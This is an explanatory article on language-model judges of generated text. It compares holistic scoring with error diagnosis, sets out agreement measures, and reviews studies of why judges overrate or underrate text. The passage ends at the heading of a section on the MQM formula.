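# Language-Model Judges of Generated Text: Overall Scores Compared with Diagnosing Errors First

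## How does a language model grade text, and how is its agreement with people measured?

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades text, usually text that another model wrote. Researchers and developers use judges to compare translation systems, summarisers, question generators and chatbots, because human graders are slow and expensive. The usual practice is holistic scoring, in which the judge gives a score, overall or for each criterion, without recording the errors behind it. Several studies have found that these scores are too high for poor text. One proposed remedy is error diagnosis, in which the judge or a separate model finds the errors and names their types before the text is scored. Whether this brings scores closer to those of human raters depends partly on how agreement is measured, because the common measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

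### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

A judge needs the text and, for most tasks, the source it was based on. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) lists the usual sources, which are the foreign-language original for a translation, the document for a summary, and the conversation so far for a chatbot's reply. Some prompts add a reference, an answer that a person wrote or checked. The prompt then names a criterion, such as fluency or accuracy, and gives a scale with a description of what its points mean.

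Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ErrEval*, who study reading questions that models write about a passage, put the whole arrangement into one line:

(s, r) = F(p, a, q, c, err)

Here p is the passage, a is the expected answer, q is the question being judged, and c is the criterion with its scoring rules. The judge F returns a score s and a reason r. The optional last input, err, holds information about errors in the question. Without it, the judge scores holistically.

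The prompt in Narayanan (2026), *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, contains only the task, the criterion, an article and its summary, and an instruction to reply with a single digit from 1 to 5. Narayanan averages the five digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, without having the model write one. A model that puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 therefore gives the summary 4.4.

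Many prompts instead ask for reasoning before the score, a technique called chain-of-thought. A language model produces its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on what precedes it, so the reasoning can affect the score only if it comes first. The benefit is uncertain. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), performance fell in 45% of cases when judges were asked to reason first. Showing the judge four examples with human grades helped almost every model.

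A judge can also reason before scoring without diagnosing errors, for example by writing general remarks that name no specific error. Fu and colleagues class the baseline prompt in their experiments as holistic, even though it guides the judge through the evaluation step by step.

Small changes to the prompt can also affect a judge's scoring. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) added typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to judge prompts and computed how much the scoring behaviour varied, treating values under 0.1 as acceptable. For the factual consistency of summaries, the value was 0.05 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also point out that models use different parts of a scale, so one judge may use all five points while another uses only the top three.

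### One flawed text, graded both ways

Suppose a council notice reads, "The library will close for repairs on 3 May and reopen in September." A model summarises it as "The library closes on 3 June and will reopens in September." A holistic judge, asked to rate accuracy on a three-point scale, might give the summary a 3 and comment that it is clear and covers both the closure and the reopening. This output doesn't show whether the judge failed to detect the wrong date or detected it and gave it little weight.

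Error diagnosis leaves something to check:

| Error span | Type | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| "3 June" | Factual error | Major |
| "will reopens" | Grammar | Minor |

The span is the exact stretch of text at fault. The type comes from an error taxonomy, a fixed list of errors the rater may choose from, and the severity (usually minor, major or critical) is how much harm the error does. A 3 for accuracy is hard to defend with this list of errors in view. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for translation, uses a formula to turn the list into a score. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the rater marks the errors and then chooses the score. Asking for a list doesn't guarantee a good one, since a judge that overlooks the date when scoring may also overlook it when diagnosing.

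### Ten texts and two judges

To compare the measures of agreement, take ten texts that people have scored from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), and two invented judges.

| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Judge A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Judge B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

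Which judge is better depends on the row one reads:

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Exact agreement | 40% | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Cohen's kappa, quadratic weights | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Mean signed difference | +0.6 | 0 |
| Overestimation rate | 50% | 33% |
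| True positive rate | 100% | 75% |
| True negative rate | 50% | 67% |

**Correlation.** Pearson's r measures how closely the judge's scores y follow a straight line when plotted against the human scores x:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Pearson's correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. The formula uses only each score's distance from that rater's own average, so a judge could add a full point to every text's score and r would not change. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses correlation only as a first filter. Of the 54 models it tested on grading answers, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with people, but only 27 also matched people's actual scores about as well as people match each other's.

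Rank correlation compares the order of scores and ignores the distances between them. Spearman's version is Pearson's r computed on ranks. Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs of texts that the judge and the people put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. Both measures are sensible if the purpose is ranking. Agreement can be measured at segment level, on single texts, or at system level, on the order of the systems that wrote them. A judge can be unreliable on single texts and still order the systems correctly, because errors partly cancel over many texts.

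**Agreement on the score itself.** Exact agreement is the share of texts on which the two scores are identical. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate: if nine texts in ten deserve a 3, a judge that always answers 3 reaches 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With Pₒ for the observed agreement and Pₑ for the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each score,

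κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Judge A matches people on 40% of texts, but it would match them on 37% by chance, so its kappa is (0.40 − 0.37)/(1 − 0.37), or about 0.05. Correcting for chance often makes a large difference in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a dataset with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the best models agreed with people 79% of the time, while kappa between people and models ranged from 0.34 to 0.44.

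Plain kappa treats all disagreements the same, regardless of their size. Quadratically weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. In the example, this reverses the ranking of the two judges, because Judge A is never off by more than one point and Judge B is off by two points twice. The weighted form is usually the better choice for an ordered scale, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses it for its one graded criterion for this reason.

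Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Studies with several human raters favour it because it handles any number of raters, missing data and ordered scales. A low kappa or alpha may come from a lenient judge, a harsh one or an erratic one, and neither statistic can be used to tell which.

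The mean signed difference is the average of judge score minus human score, so a positive value means the judge overrates on the whole. Errors in opposite directions cancel, which is why Judge B has a difference of zero despite getting four texts in ten wrong. The mean absolute error ignores the sign, so errors can't cancel. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports mean absolute error alongside the correlations because a judge with a constant offset can correlate well with human scores and still be far from them.

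Fu and colleagues define the overestimation rate for a three-point scale as the share of texts scored 2 or lower by people that the judge scores 3. This measure directly addresses the concern that judges give top marks to poor text.

Calculating true positive and true negative rates requires classifying each output as good or bad. The true positive rate is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. If only a 3 counts as good, the true negative rate is one minus the overestimation rate. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a judge that accepts everything has a perfect true positive rate. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) gives an example from the marking of mathematics answers. Gemma-2-27b had a false positive rate of 15% and no false negatives, while GPT-4o had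 no false positives and a false negative rate of 10%. All the errors involved units, with Gemma-2-27b too lenient about them and GPT-4o too strict.

### Ranking well while inflating, and the trouble at the bottom of the scale

Judge A ranks the texts in almost the same order as people do, but it scores every text they placed below the top higher than they did. It might be good enough for choosing between two systems, but if it were used to keep bad texts out of a product, it would let half of them through. A judge's scores can therefore correlate highly with people's and still be too generous.

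An overestimation rate alone does not prove that a judge is lenient. When people give a text the lowest score, the judge can only match it or go higher, so any error counts as an overestimate, whatever its cause. Judge B scores neither higher nor lower than people on average, yet it overestimates a third of the low-scored texts. A judge that picked scores at random, in the same proportions as people use them (30% ones, 30% twos, 40% threes), would have a mean signed difference of zero in the long run but would give the top score to 40% of the low-scored texts. The overestimation rate therefore needs to be read alongside either the mean signed difference or the share of top-scored texts that the judge marks down. That share is 25% for Judge B and 0% for Judge A. Judge A is lenient because it overestimates 50% of the low-scored texts but marks down none of the top-scored ones.

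Choosing texts for their low human scores can also inflate a judge's overestimation rate. Human scores contain errors, so the chosen texts will include some that the raters marked too harshly, and a new human rater would tend to score those higher too. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found a related effect when they selected code summaries on which raters disagreed. GPT-4-turbo appeared to outdo the human raters on those summaries, but so did a human whom they put in the judge's place. Overestimation rates could be checked in the same way, by computing the rate for a held-out person and measuring how much higher the judge's is.

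### Human scores as a yardstick

All these measures treat the human score as correct, though it is often an average or median over people who disagree. In ratings examined by He and colleagues, six people scored each commit message (a programmer's short note explaining a code change) from 0 to 4, and their scores differed by at least two points on nearly half of the messages. A judge's agreement with people therefore means little unless we know how well people agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, for example, a judge's kappa of 0.77 on one criterion looks good because kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88.

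Even this comparison can be unfair to the humans. The median of several raters' scores is less noisy than one rater's scores, so a judge measured against the median has an easier target than a person measured against another person. He et al. instead compare each rater with the median of the others. By this measure, the best judge from each of three earlier software studies fell below the human baseline overall.

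Agreement also depends on which people did the rating. The SummEval dataset contains 1,600 machine-written summaries with separate scores from three experts and five crowdworkers. Narayanan found that the same judge correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts, depending on the criterion, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers. One crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others', so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. Their scores varied with the source article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. Raters can therefore be consistent about something other than the quality being measured. Narayanan concludes that the two panels are not interchangeable, but does not claim that the experts were right.

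### The alternative annotator test

No threshold on any of these measures determines whether a judge may replace a human rater. Calderon and colleagues proposed a statistical test for this, the alternative annotator test, which checks whether the model represents a group of raters about as well as a member of the group does. The test needs at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 scored texts.

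1. Set one rater aside. On each text, measure how close the model's score comes to the remaining raters' scores, and how close the absent rater's score comes to them.
2. Compute the share of texts on which the model is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly larger than the person's share minus an allowance ε, which reflects the lower cost of the model. The suggested values are 0.2 where the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
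4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

With experts, then, if the person is at least as close on 80% of texts, the model's share must be significantly above 60%. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when this allowance, ε, was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05. At their recommended values, with no examples in the prompt, almost all of the six models passed on four of the ten datasets, and none passed on SummEval as a whole.

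On SummEval's consistency criterion, people gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-7B also gave it to most summaries and passed on that criterion, although its scores over the whole dataset correlated only 0.12 with the human scores. Most of the other models gave the top score far less often. When nearly all texts are good, a lenient judge can pass because its mistakes on the few poor texts have little effect on the result. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight in such cases.

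The test also requires the same people to score all the texts, which is rare in large annotation projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human scores for each text, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha (α) drops by more than a small margin. By default, the disagreement, 1 − α, may grow by up to a tenth. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 35.3% of model-dataset pairs passed with a prompt that asked for reasoning first, and 37.3% passed with a plain prompt. When each model used whichever prompt suited it best, 47.3% passed.

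Passing the test means little if the human raters barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. They also acknowledge that their test, like any test built on human scores, can't detect a bias that the raters and the model share. If the people who graded the library summary had also missed the wrong date, a judge that gave it a 3 would count as accurate.

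## Do language-model judges overrate poor text, and why?

Many judges overrate poor text, but not all do. Some have accepted most of the faulty feedback on student programs and scored search passages well above human labels. Others have been stricter than people on learners' essays, dialogues and legal questions. The same model can be lenient on one criterion and strict on another when scoring the same texts. Researchers have tested only some of the proposed explanations, and none of these explains every case.

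### Feedback on student programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then labelled every comment valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the roughly 6,000 comments written by six of the models. A comment was invalid if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that did not exist in the student's program.

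Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid ones (83.8%), so it caught more bad comments partly by rejecting more comments overall. Jain and colleagues call the general pattern "agreeableness", but the term doesn't explain why it happens.

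Overall accuracy hides this weakness, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. The table shows how a judge with a true positive rate of 96% and a true negative rate of 25% would classify 1,000 comments if that share were invalid, and if a much larger share were.

| | 75 invalid comments | 500 invalid comments |
|---|---|---|
| Valid comments accepted | 888 of 925 | 480 of 500 |
| Invalid comments rejected | 19 of 75 | 125 of 500 |
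| Accuracy | 91% | 61% |
| True share of valid comments | 92.5% | 50% |
| Share that the judge accepts | 94% | 86% |

With 75 invalid comments, the judge is 91% accurate, slightly worse than the 92.5% it would score by accepting every comment, and only a third of the comments it rejects are invalid. Its estimate of the share of valid comments is still only two points too high. With 500 invalid comments, that estimate is about 36 points too high. A judge that developers have checked only on a strong system's output may therefore fail badly on a weak system's.

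The judges' verdicts do contain some information, since a judge with these rates rejects invalid comments about six times as often as valid ones. Jain and colleagues found that the judges usually overestimated quality, but the largest error was an underestimate. One judge accepted 75.2% of the comments from Qwen Coder Plus, while the experts accepted 92.8%.

Combining the judges' votes improved the estimated share of valid comments more than it improved the verdicts on individual comments. Under majority voting, a comment counted as valid if at least eight of the 14 judges accepted it. The largest error in the estimated share fell from 17.6 points with the worst single judge to 14.8 with majority voting. Much of the remaining error came from formatting problems, which left about 9.7% of the verdicts missing or unreadable and made it harder for a comment to reach eight votes. After Jain and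 colleagues repaired most of these verdicts, the largest error fell to 4.8 points.

They then tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four judges call it invalid. The largest error fell to 2.8 points, and the true negative rate was 30.9%, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote. The comparison slightly favours the veto because the researchers used the human labels to choose the threshold of four. Even so, the veto accepted 69% of the invalid comments. It estimates the average well largely because its mistakes offset each other. If 7.5% of comments are invalid, accepting 69% of those adds about five points to the estimate, and rejecting 4.5% of the valid comments subtracts about four. The statistical correction that Jain and colleagues propose also estimates a system's average quality, so it doesn't identify the invalid comments either.

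### Search passages

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, studied judges that rate how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 (non-relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The passages come from a search collection, so a poor one is irrelevant to the query but may be well written. The researchers compared the ratings of four small open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, with the human labels in two public test collections.

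Compared with people's scores, the judges overrated 45% to 67% of passages and underrated 5% to 12%, depending on the model and the collection. When the judges could only label a passage relevant or not relevant, they overrated 19% to 45% of passages and underrated 2% to 11%.

Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because a judge can't underrate a passage that people scored 0. But these judges scored 0.46 to 0.90 points too high on average, which is a lot on a 0-to-3 scale. They rarely gave irrelevant passages a 3 but often gave them a 1 or a 2.

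The models' confidence did not help identify the errors. In the 2019 collection, Gemma-3-4B gave its chosen label an average probability of 98.7% when it correctly accepted a passage and 98.9% when it wrongly accepted one.

All four models are small, and Yu and colleagues used variants of a single prompt, so larger models might do better. But there is some evidence that stronger models are lenient too. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five frontier judges with subject experts and found that four scored too high on average, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.1 points too low on a percentage scale. Grok 4.3 was only 2.0 points too high on average because many of its errors cancelled out, but its mean absolute error, 13.0 points, was the largest of the five. Hada and colleagues, cited in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026), compared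 uncalibrated judges with 20,000 judgments by native speakers and found that the judges systematically inflated scores.

### Summaries

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges can identify the poor summaries in SummEval. They counted a summary as poor on a criterion if its expert raters, who developed summarisation systems, scored it 3 or lower out of 5. The judges wrote an analysis before giving each score.

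The results for GPT-4, one of the best judges in the study, differ greatly between criteria. The figures for how often it gave a poor score are calculated from the precision and recall that Li and colleagues report.

| Criterion | Poor according to developers | Poor according to GPT-4 | Share of poor summaries that GPT-4 found | Share of GPT-4's poor scores that developers shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
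| Coherence | 41% | 25% | 48% | 79% |
| Consistency with the article | 10% | 10% | 71% | 65% |
| Fluency | 7% | 6% | 43% | 52% |
| Relevance | 21% | 33% | 69% | 44% |

GPT-4 was lenient on coherence, where it missed more than half of the poor summaries and rarely marked down a good one. On relevance it was too strict, and most of the summaries it marked down were acceptable to the developers. On fluency it missed 57% of the poor summaries, but it gave poor scores about as often as the developers did, and nearly half of its poor scores went to summaries they considered acceptable. A low true negative rate can therefore come from inaccuracy rather than leniency.

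People without expertise did worse. The crowdworkers who rated SummEval found only 17% to 30% of the poor summaries, depending on the criterion. When most of the text is good, both people and language models have trouble spotting the poor text.

Li and colleagues also examined cases in which a panel of three strong models corrected one of its members. GPT-4 tended to mark down very short summaries for leaving out details, LLaMA-3-70B tended to rate longer summaries as irrelevant, and Claude Sonnet was very lenient on grammar. Because the models had different weaknesses, averaging their scores helped slightly, raising F1 (which combines precision and recall) for identifying poor summaries by 0.02 or 0.03 over the panel's best member. A panel of three weaker models did worse than its best member on coherence, with an F1 of 0.66 against 0.69. These models are now old, so the pattern across criteria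 matters more than the exact figures.

### Judges that score too low

The most extensive evidence of harshness is in Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They tested three recent, lower-priced language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two "decision models" (Jev and Perplexity's Decider), which return a probability for each permitted score and write no text. Seven of their nine sets of human ratings used graded scales, and on six of those seven, Jev and all three language models scored lower on average than the human raters. The texts included dialogues, assistants' replies and answers to questions. The result held when the language models reasoned for longer, when they scored all criteria at once, and when more expensive models replaced them.

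The gap was largest on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by language learners. Human raters gave 36.3% of their ratings at levels 4 and 5, the top of the scale, while Jev and the three language models gave at most 4.2% there. Jev and the language models matched the human level exactly on 13% to 30% of ratings, compared with 51% for a human rater matching the average of the other raters.

Rounding exaggerates this gap. Nearly half of the ELLIPSE averages fell halfway between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded those up. The Decider scored 0.46 levels too low against the rounded-up labels, 0.23 too low against the raw averages, and almost exactly right against labels rounded down. Rounding can't account for all of the harshness, though. On the same essays and labels, the Decider was right 47% to 51% of the time, and Jev only 13% to 15%.

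Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues (2026) found one lenient judge and one harsh one in their benchmark *RUMBA*, which tests whether a chatbot remembers facts from earlier conversations. A judge compares each answer with a reference and labels it wrong, incomplete, correct, or correct with unsupported extra details. Only the last two count as a pass. The researchers used POLLUX, a model trained as a judge for Russian, on the Russian version and DeepSeek-R1 on the English version. A linguist then reviewed the cases in which a judge disagreed with the human annotation.

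| | POLLUX (Russian) | DeepSeek-R1 (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed an answer that people passed | 37 | 11 |
| Passed an answer that people failed | 21 | 36 |

The judges used the same scoring rules, but the languages and the wording of the prompts differed, so the contrast can't be attributed to the models alone. The figures are also counts, not rates, and a judge that receives mostly correct answers has more opportunities to fail one wrongly. Both judges were wrong on only a small share of the 1,543 questions, and the table leaves out disagreements that did not affect whether the answer passed.

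The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of answers to questions about statutes, was stricter. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, but accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. Its true negative rate was about 97%, while most of the judges in Jain and colleagues' study were below 25%. Many of its mistakes may come from a stricter standard of completeness, since it could reject an accurate answer that left out detail when a human rater would accept it.

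### What separates lenient judges from harsh ones

Whether a language-model judge is lenient or harsh depends on the model and the criterion. Jev and the Decider gave very different scores to the same essays on the same criteria. On the Arabic material, GPT-5.4 was slightly strict, while four other models were lenient. GPT-4's results on coherence and relevance show the effect of the criterion.

Judges may also be too strict about faults that are easy to see and too lenient about faults that take work to verify. The harsh judges often marked texts down for being incomplete. The statute judge did this, GPT-4 did it with short summaries, and POLLUX called the answer incomplete in 32 of the 37 cases where it failed an answer that people passed. Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier research in which language models graded essays lower than people did and penalised minor errors that people discounted.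 Missing detail and small language errors are easy to notice, but to recognise wrong advice about a program, a judge has to work out what the program does. No study here tested this explanation, and GPT-4's results fit it only partly, since it was better at finding summaries that contradicted the article than at finding incoherent ones.

On ELLIPSE, the human raters had the benchmark's own instructions, while the judges had criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch had rewritten. The raters may have followed conventions that the judges never received, such as how much to expect of a language learner. The researchers call this explanation exploratory. Other possible causes they list are literal reading of the criteria, habits from shared training data, and a tendency to avoid top scores. They say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

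A judge that gives most texts a middling score will overrate the worst texts and underrate the best. It will therefore look lenient on a set of mostly weak texts and harsh on a set of mostly strong ones, even if its behaviour doesn't change. This can't explain everything, because the SummEval developers scored fluency more generously than any other criterion, and GPT-4 was not harsh on fluency.

### Surface cues

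Yu and colleagues tested directly whether superficial features raise a judge's scores. They took passages that both people and the judge had rated non-relevant and added one sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", there were three versions of the sentence:

- One answered the query without using its words, by stating that these orange cyprinids keep getting bigger throughout their lives.
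- One used the words "goldfish" and "grow" but only to say that they appeared together as an example of word grouping.
- One simply repeated the query.

Adding the sentence that answered the query usually raised a passage's score to 1 or 2. An increase is reasonable because the passage then contains an answer, and Yu and colleagues think the scores should have been higher. Adding the meaningless sentence with the query's words also raised scores, though the effect depended on the model. Gemma scored these passages about as high as those with the real answer, while Qwen-3-8B still mostly gave them 0. Repeating the query had the strongest effect. Gemma then rated most of the irrelevant passages perfectly relevant, while Mistral-7B and Qwen were less affected.

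This is good evidence that matching words can cause overrating, because the researchers changed only the added sentence. It also shows that relying on matching words can lead to underrating when a good answer uses different words from the query. It is less clear how much everyday overrating this explains. Ordinary passages don't usually begin with a copy of the query, and Qwen overrated 45% to 47% of the unaltered passages on the graded scale despite being fairly resistant to the added sentence.

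Yu and colleagues also had another model shorten or lengthen passages without changing their meaning. Every judge gave the shorter versions lower scores. Lengthening raised the scores of passages that had started low but could reduce the scores of those that had started high. This is weak evidence that judges prefer length, because the researchers had chosen the passages by their original scores. Random variation between two scorings would produce the same pattern, and a passage at the bottom of the scale can only move up. Switching sentences between active and passive voice had almost no systematic effect.

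### A preference for probable text

A language model assigns probabilities to text, so a judge might give high scores to any text it assigns a high probability, including fluent text with serious faults. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of scoring text on eight datasets with human ratings. One was to prompt a model for a score. The other was to calculate perplexity without any prompt. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under the model.

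On criteria about writing quality, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for prompted scores. On a dataset of step-by-step reasoning, its correlation was only 0.16, compared with 0.39 for judges with a full scoring guide. Detailed instructions improved the correlation by at most 0.04 on average. One possible explanation is that judges follow the instructions only in part and give higher scores to text that resembles their training data.

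If language-model judges favor more probable text, they should overrate fluent text with bad reasoning. Murugadoss and colleagues did not check this. They showed that probability and prompted scores both correlate with human ratings, but that could be because good writing is also more probable. One could test the explanation by comparing texts with the same human score and checking whether the judge gives higher scores to the more probable ones.

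Other research is mixed on whether judges overrate text because it is familiar. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier findings that judges recognise and favour their own output, and that this is linked to how familiar the text is. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compared judges' scores for the same content in 23 languages and found higher scores in languages with less training data. Models usually assign lower probability to text in such languages, so if judges simply preferred probable text, these scores would be lower. Language still predicted the score after the researchers controlled for the probability the model assigned to the text. Familiarity may well affect some comparisons, but there is no good evidence that it is the main reason for overrating.

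### Faults the judge cannot recognise

A language-model judge may accept a plausible wrong answer if it lacks the information needed to identify the right one. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), supplying such information raised a judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive and true negative rates (guessing would give 0.5). The judge scored 0.645 with neither the relevant background knowledge nor a reference answer, 0.852 with the background knowledge, and 0.919 with a reference answer instead.

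Lack of information was thus a major source of error in that task. Some of the gain from the reference answer is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference and the judge only has to match the two. We also can't tell from balanced accuracy whether the errors without help were mostly lenient. The study also concludes that a reference can do harm when many different answers would be acceptable, as with summaries, because the judge may treat an acceptable difference as an error. The evidence for this is weaker. In one comparison, a reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two ways of counting.

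Jain and colleagues' results are harder to explain by lack of ability. The six models whose feedback the experts checked wrote valid comments 87% to 95% of the time, so they could do the task. Yet most judges accepted at least three-quarters of the invalid comments. Lack of ability could still explain this if the invalid comments mostly concerned programs that were difficult for all the models. Because the same models wrote and judged the feedback, it would help to check whether a model rejects invalid comments more often on programs for which it wrote valid ones.

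### Avoiding the bottom of the scale

A judge may notice that a text is bad and still avoid the lowest score. Yu and colleagues describe a "systematic reluctance" to label passages non-relevant, because judges often gave irrelevant passages a 1 or a 2. When they merged the four levels into two, with 0 and 1 as not relevant, the overrating rate fell below the rate for judges given only two options from the start. Many of the errors on the four-point scale were therefore too small to make an irrelevant passage count as relevant.

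*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports a similar tendency. Twelve judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts without reference answers, and their scores bunched near the top of the scale. The study attributes this to most responses seeming strong when the judge has nothing to compare them with. Bunching alone doesn't prove overrating, though, because the responses may have deserved high scores.

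Reluctance to use low scores can't be the whole explanation, even for search passages. Yu and colleagues also asked the judges to choose the better of two passages, which involves no scale. They presented each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the judge's preference changed with the order. Ties made up 24% to 45% of the results. Even when one passage was among the best for the query and the other was irrelevant, the judges failed to distinguish them in nearly a third of cases. A different scale would not fix this, because the judges often couldn't tell good passages from bad ones.

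In the ELLIPSE results, most of the judges almost never used the top two levels, which suggests that they avoid high scores as well as low ones. Some judges may avoid extreme scores in general, and others may have learned a typical score from their training data, but neither explanation has been tested directly.

### A score with no record of faults

A judge that gives only an overall score never has to write down any faults, so readers can't tell from the score whether it checked the text carefully. This is the main argument for diagnosing errors first, and the reasoning behind Fu and colleagues' ErrEval.

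None of the studies above tested this argument by comparing the same judge with and without a list of errors, but their results do limit it. Li and colleagues' judges analysed each summary before scoring it, and GPT-4 still missed more than half of the incoherent ones, so general analysis isn't enough. The judges of program feedback gave a verdict of valid or invalid, so leniency doesn't depend on numerical scores. Most of the judges on ELLIPSE scored too low without listing any errors, so holistic scoring doesn't always lead to high scores, although it may make faults easier to overlook.

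### Missing a fault and failing to penalise it

A judge that gives full marks to the library summary may have missed the wrong date, or may have detected it without lowering the score. Both failures produce the same score but need different remedies.

RUMBA contains some evidence on how often each happens. Shevtsova and colleagues found that the most common problem was failing to work out whether an answer had the same key meaning as the reference, which accounted for 50 of POLLUX's errors and 87 of DeepSeek-R1's. In another 21 of POLLUX's errors, the judge's reasoning was mostly plausible but its verdict did not follow from it. These counts include answers that the judge underrated, but they suggest that misreading the answer is the more common failure. DeepSeek-R1 also labelled 30 wrong answers as merely incomplete. It often recognised that an answer had a problem but underestimated how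 serious it was.

It can be hard to say whether a penalty is too small, because examiners can disagree about how many marks to deduct for the same fault. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), one Thai bar exam candidate reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the legal provision that decided the case. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all pointed out the omission and gave the answer 5.5 or 6 marks. One human examiner gave it one mark because of the omission, but two others gave it 7 and 8. The models were far too lenient by the first examiner's standard and slightly too strict by the others'.

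Error diagnosis mainly addresses missed faults, because it makes the judge search the text for specific problems. It helps much less when the judge already detects the problems but treats them as minor. Such a judge could list a wrong date in a summary as a minor error and still give the summary a high score. The score then depends on the severity the judge assigns to each error and on how many points an error of that severity takes off.

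## How does a list of errors become a score?

Translation researchers had rules for turning marked errors into scores before language-model judges existed, and developers of error-diagnosing judges have borrowed many of them. Some of these rules fix the number of points deducted for each error, while others let the rater decide the score. The choice of rule determines how much a wrong diagnosis can change the score.

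### Why translation researchers began marking errors

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. For a long time it asked raters, many of them crowdworkers or researchers, to give each passage a single score. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) argued that such scores become unreliable as translations improve, because noise and bias in the ratings can hide small differences between systems. They also argued that raters should write down a translation's faults, since anyone who scores it is already identifying them implicitly.

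The comparison used news texts from WMT 2020, with 1,418 segments (short passages, often single sentences) for English to German and 2,000 for Chinese to English. Each segment had ten translations. People had written three of the German ones and two of the English ones. Professional translators marked the errors, three to each segment. A separate group of professionals gave each segment a single score from 0 to 6, and so did crowdworkers.

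Every human translation scored better than every machine translation when scores were based on the marked errors. In German, the human versions lost 0.75 to 1.41 points per segment, and the machine versions lost 2.02 to 2.99. WMT's original scores gave a very different ranking, and for Chinese to English the two rankings were negatively correlated. The professionals ranked one German version, a deliberately free paraphrase by linguists, third of the ten, while WMT's raters had ranked it last.

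Much of this change came from using professional translators, not from marking errors. The professionals who gave only single scores also ranked all the human translations first, and their ranking of the systems mostly agreed with the error-based one. The two methods agreed less on individual segments, where Kendall's tau was about 0.5. Freitag and colleagues treated the error-based scores as the standard, so their study can't show which method was right when they disagreed.

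### The MQM formula

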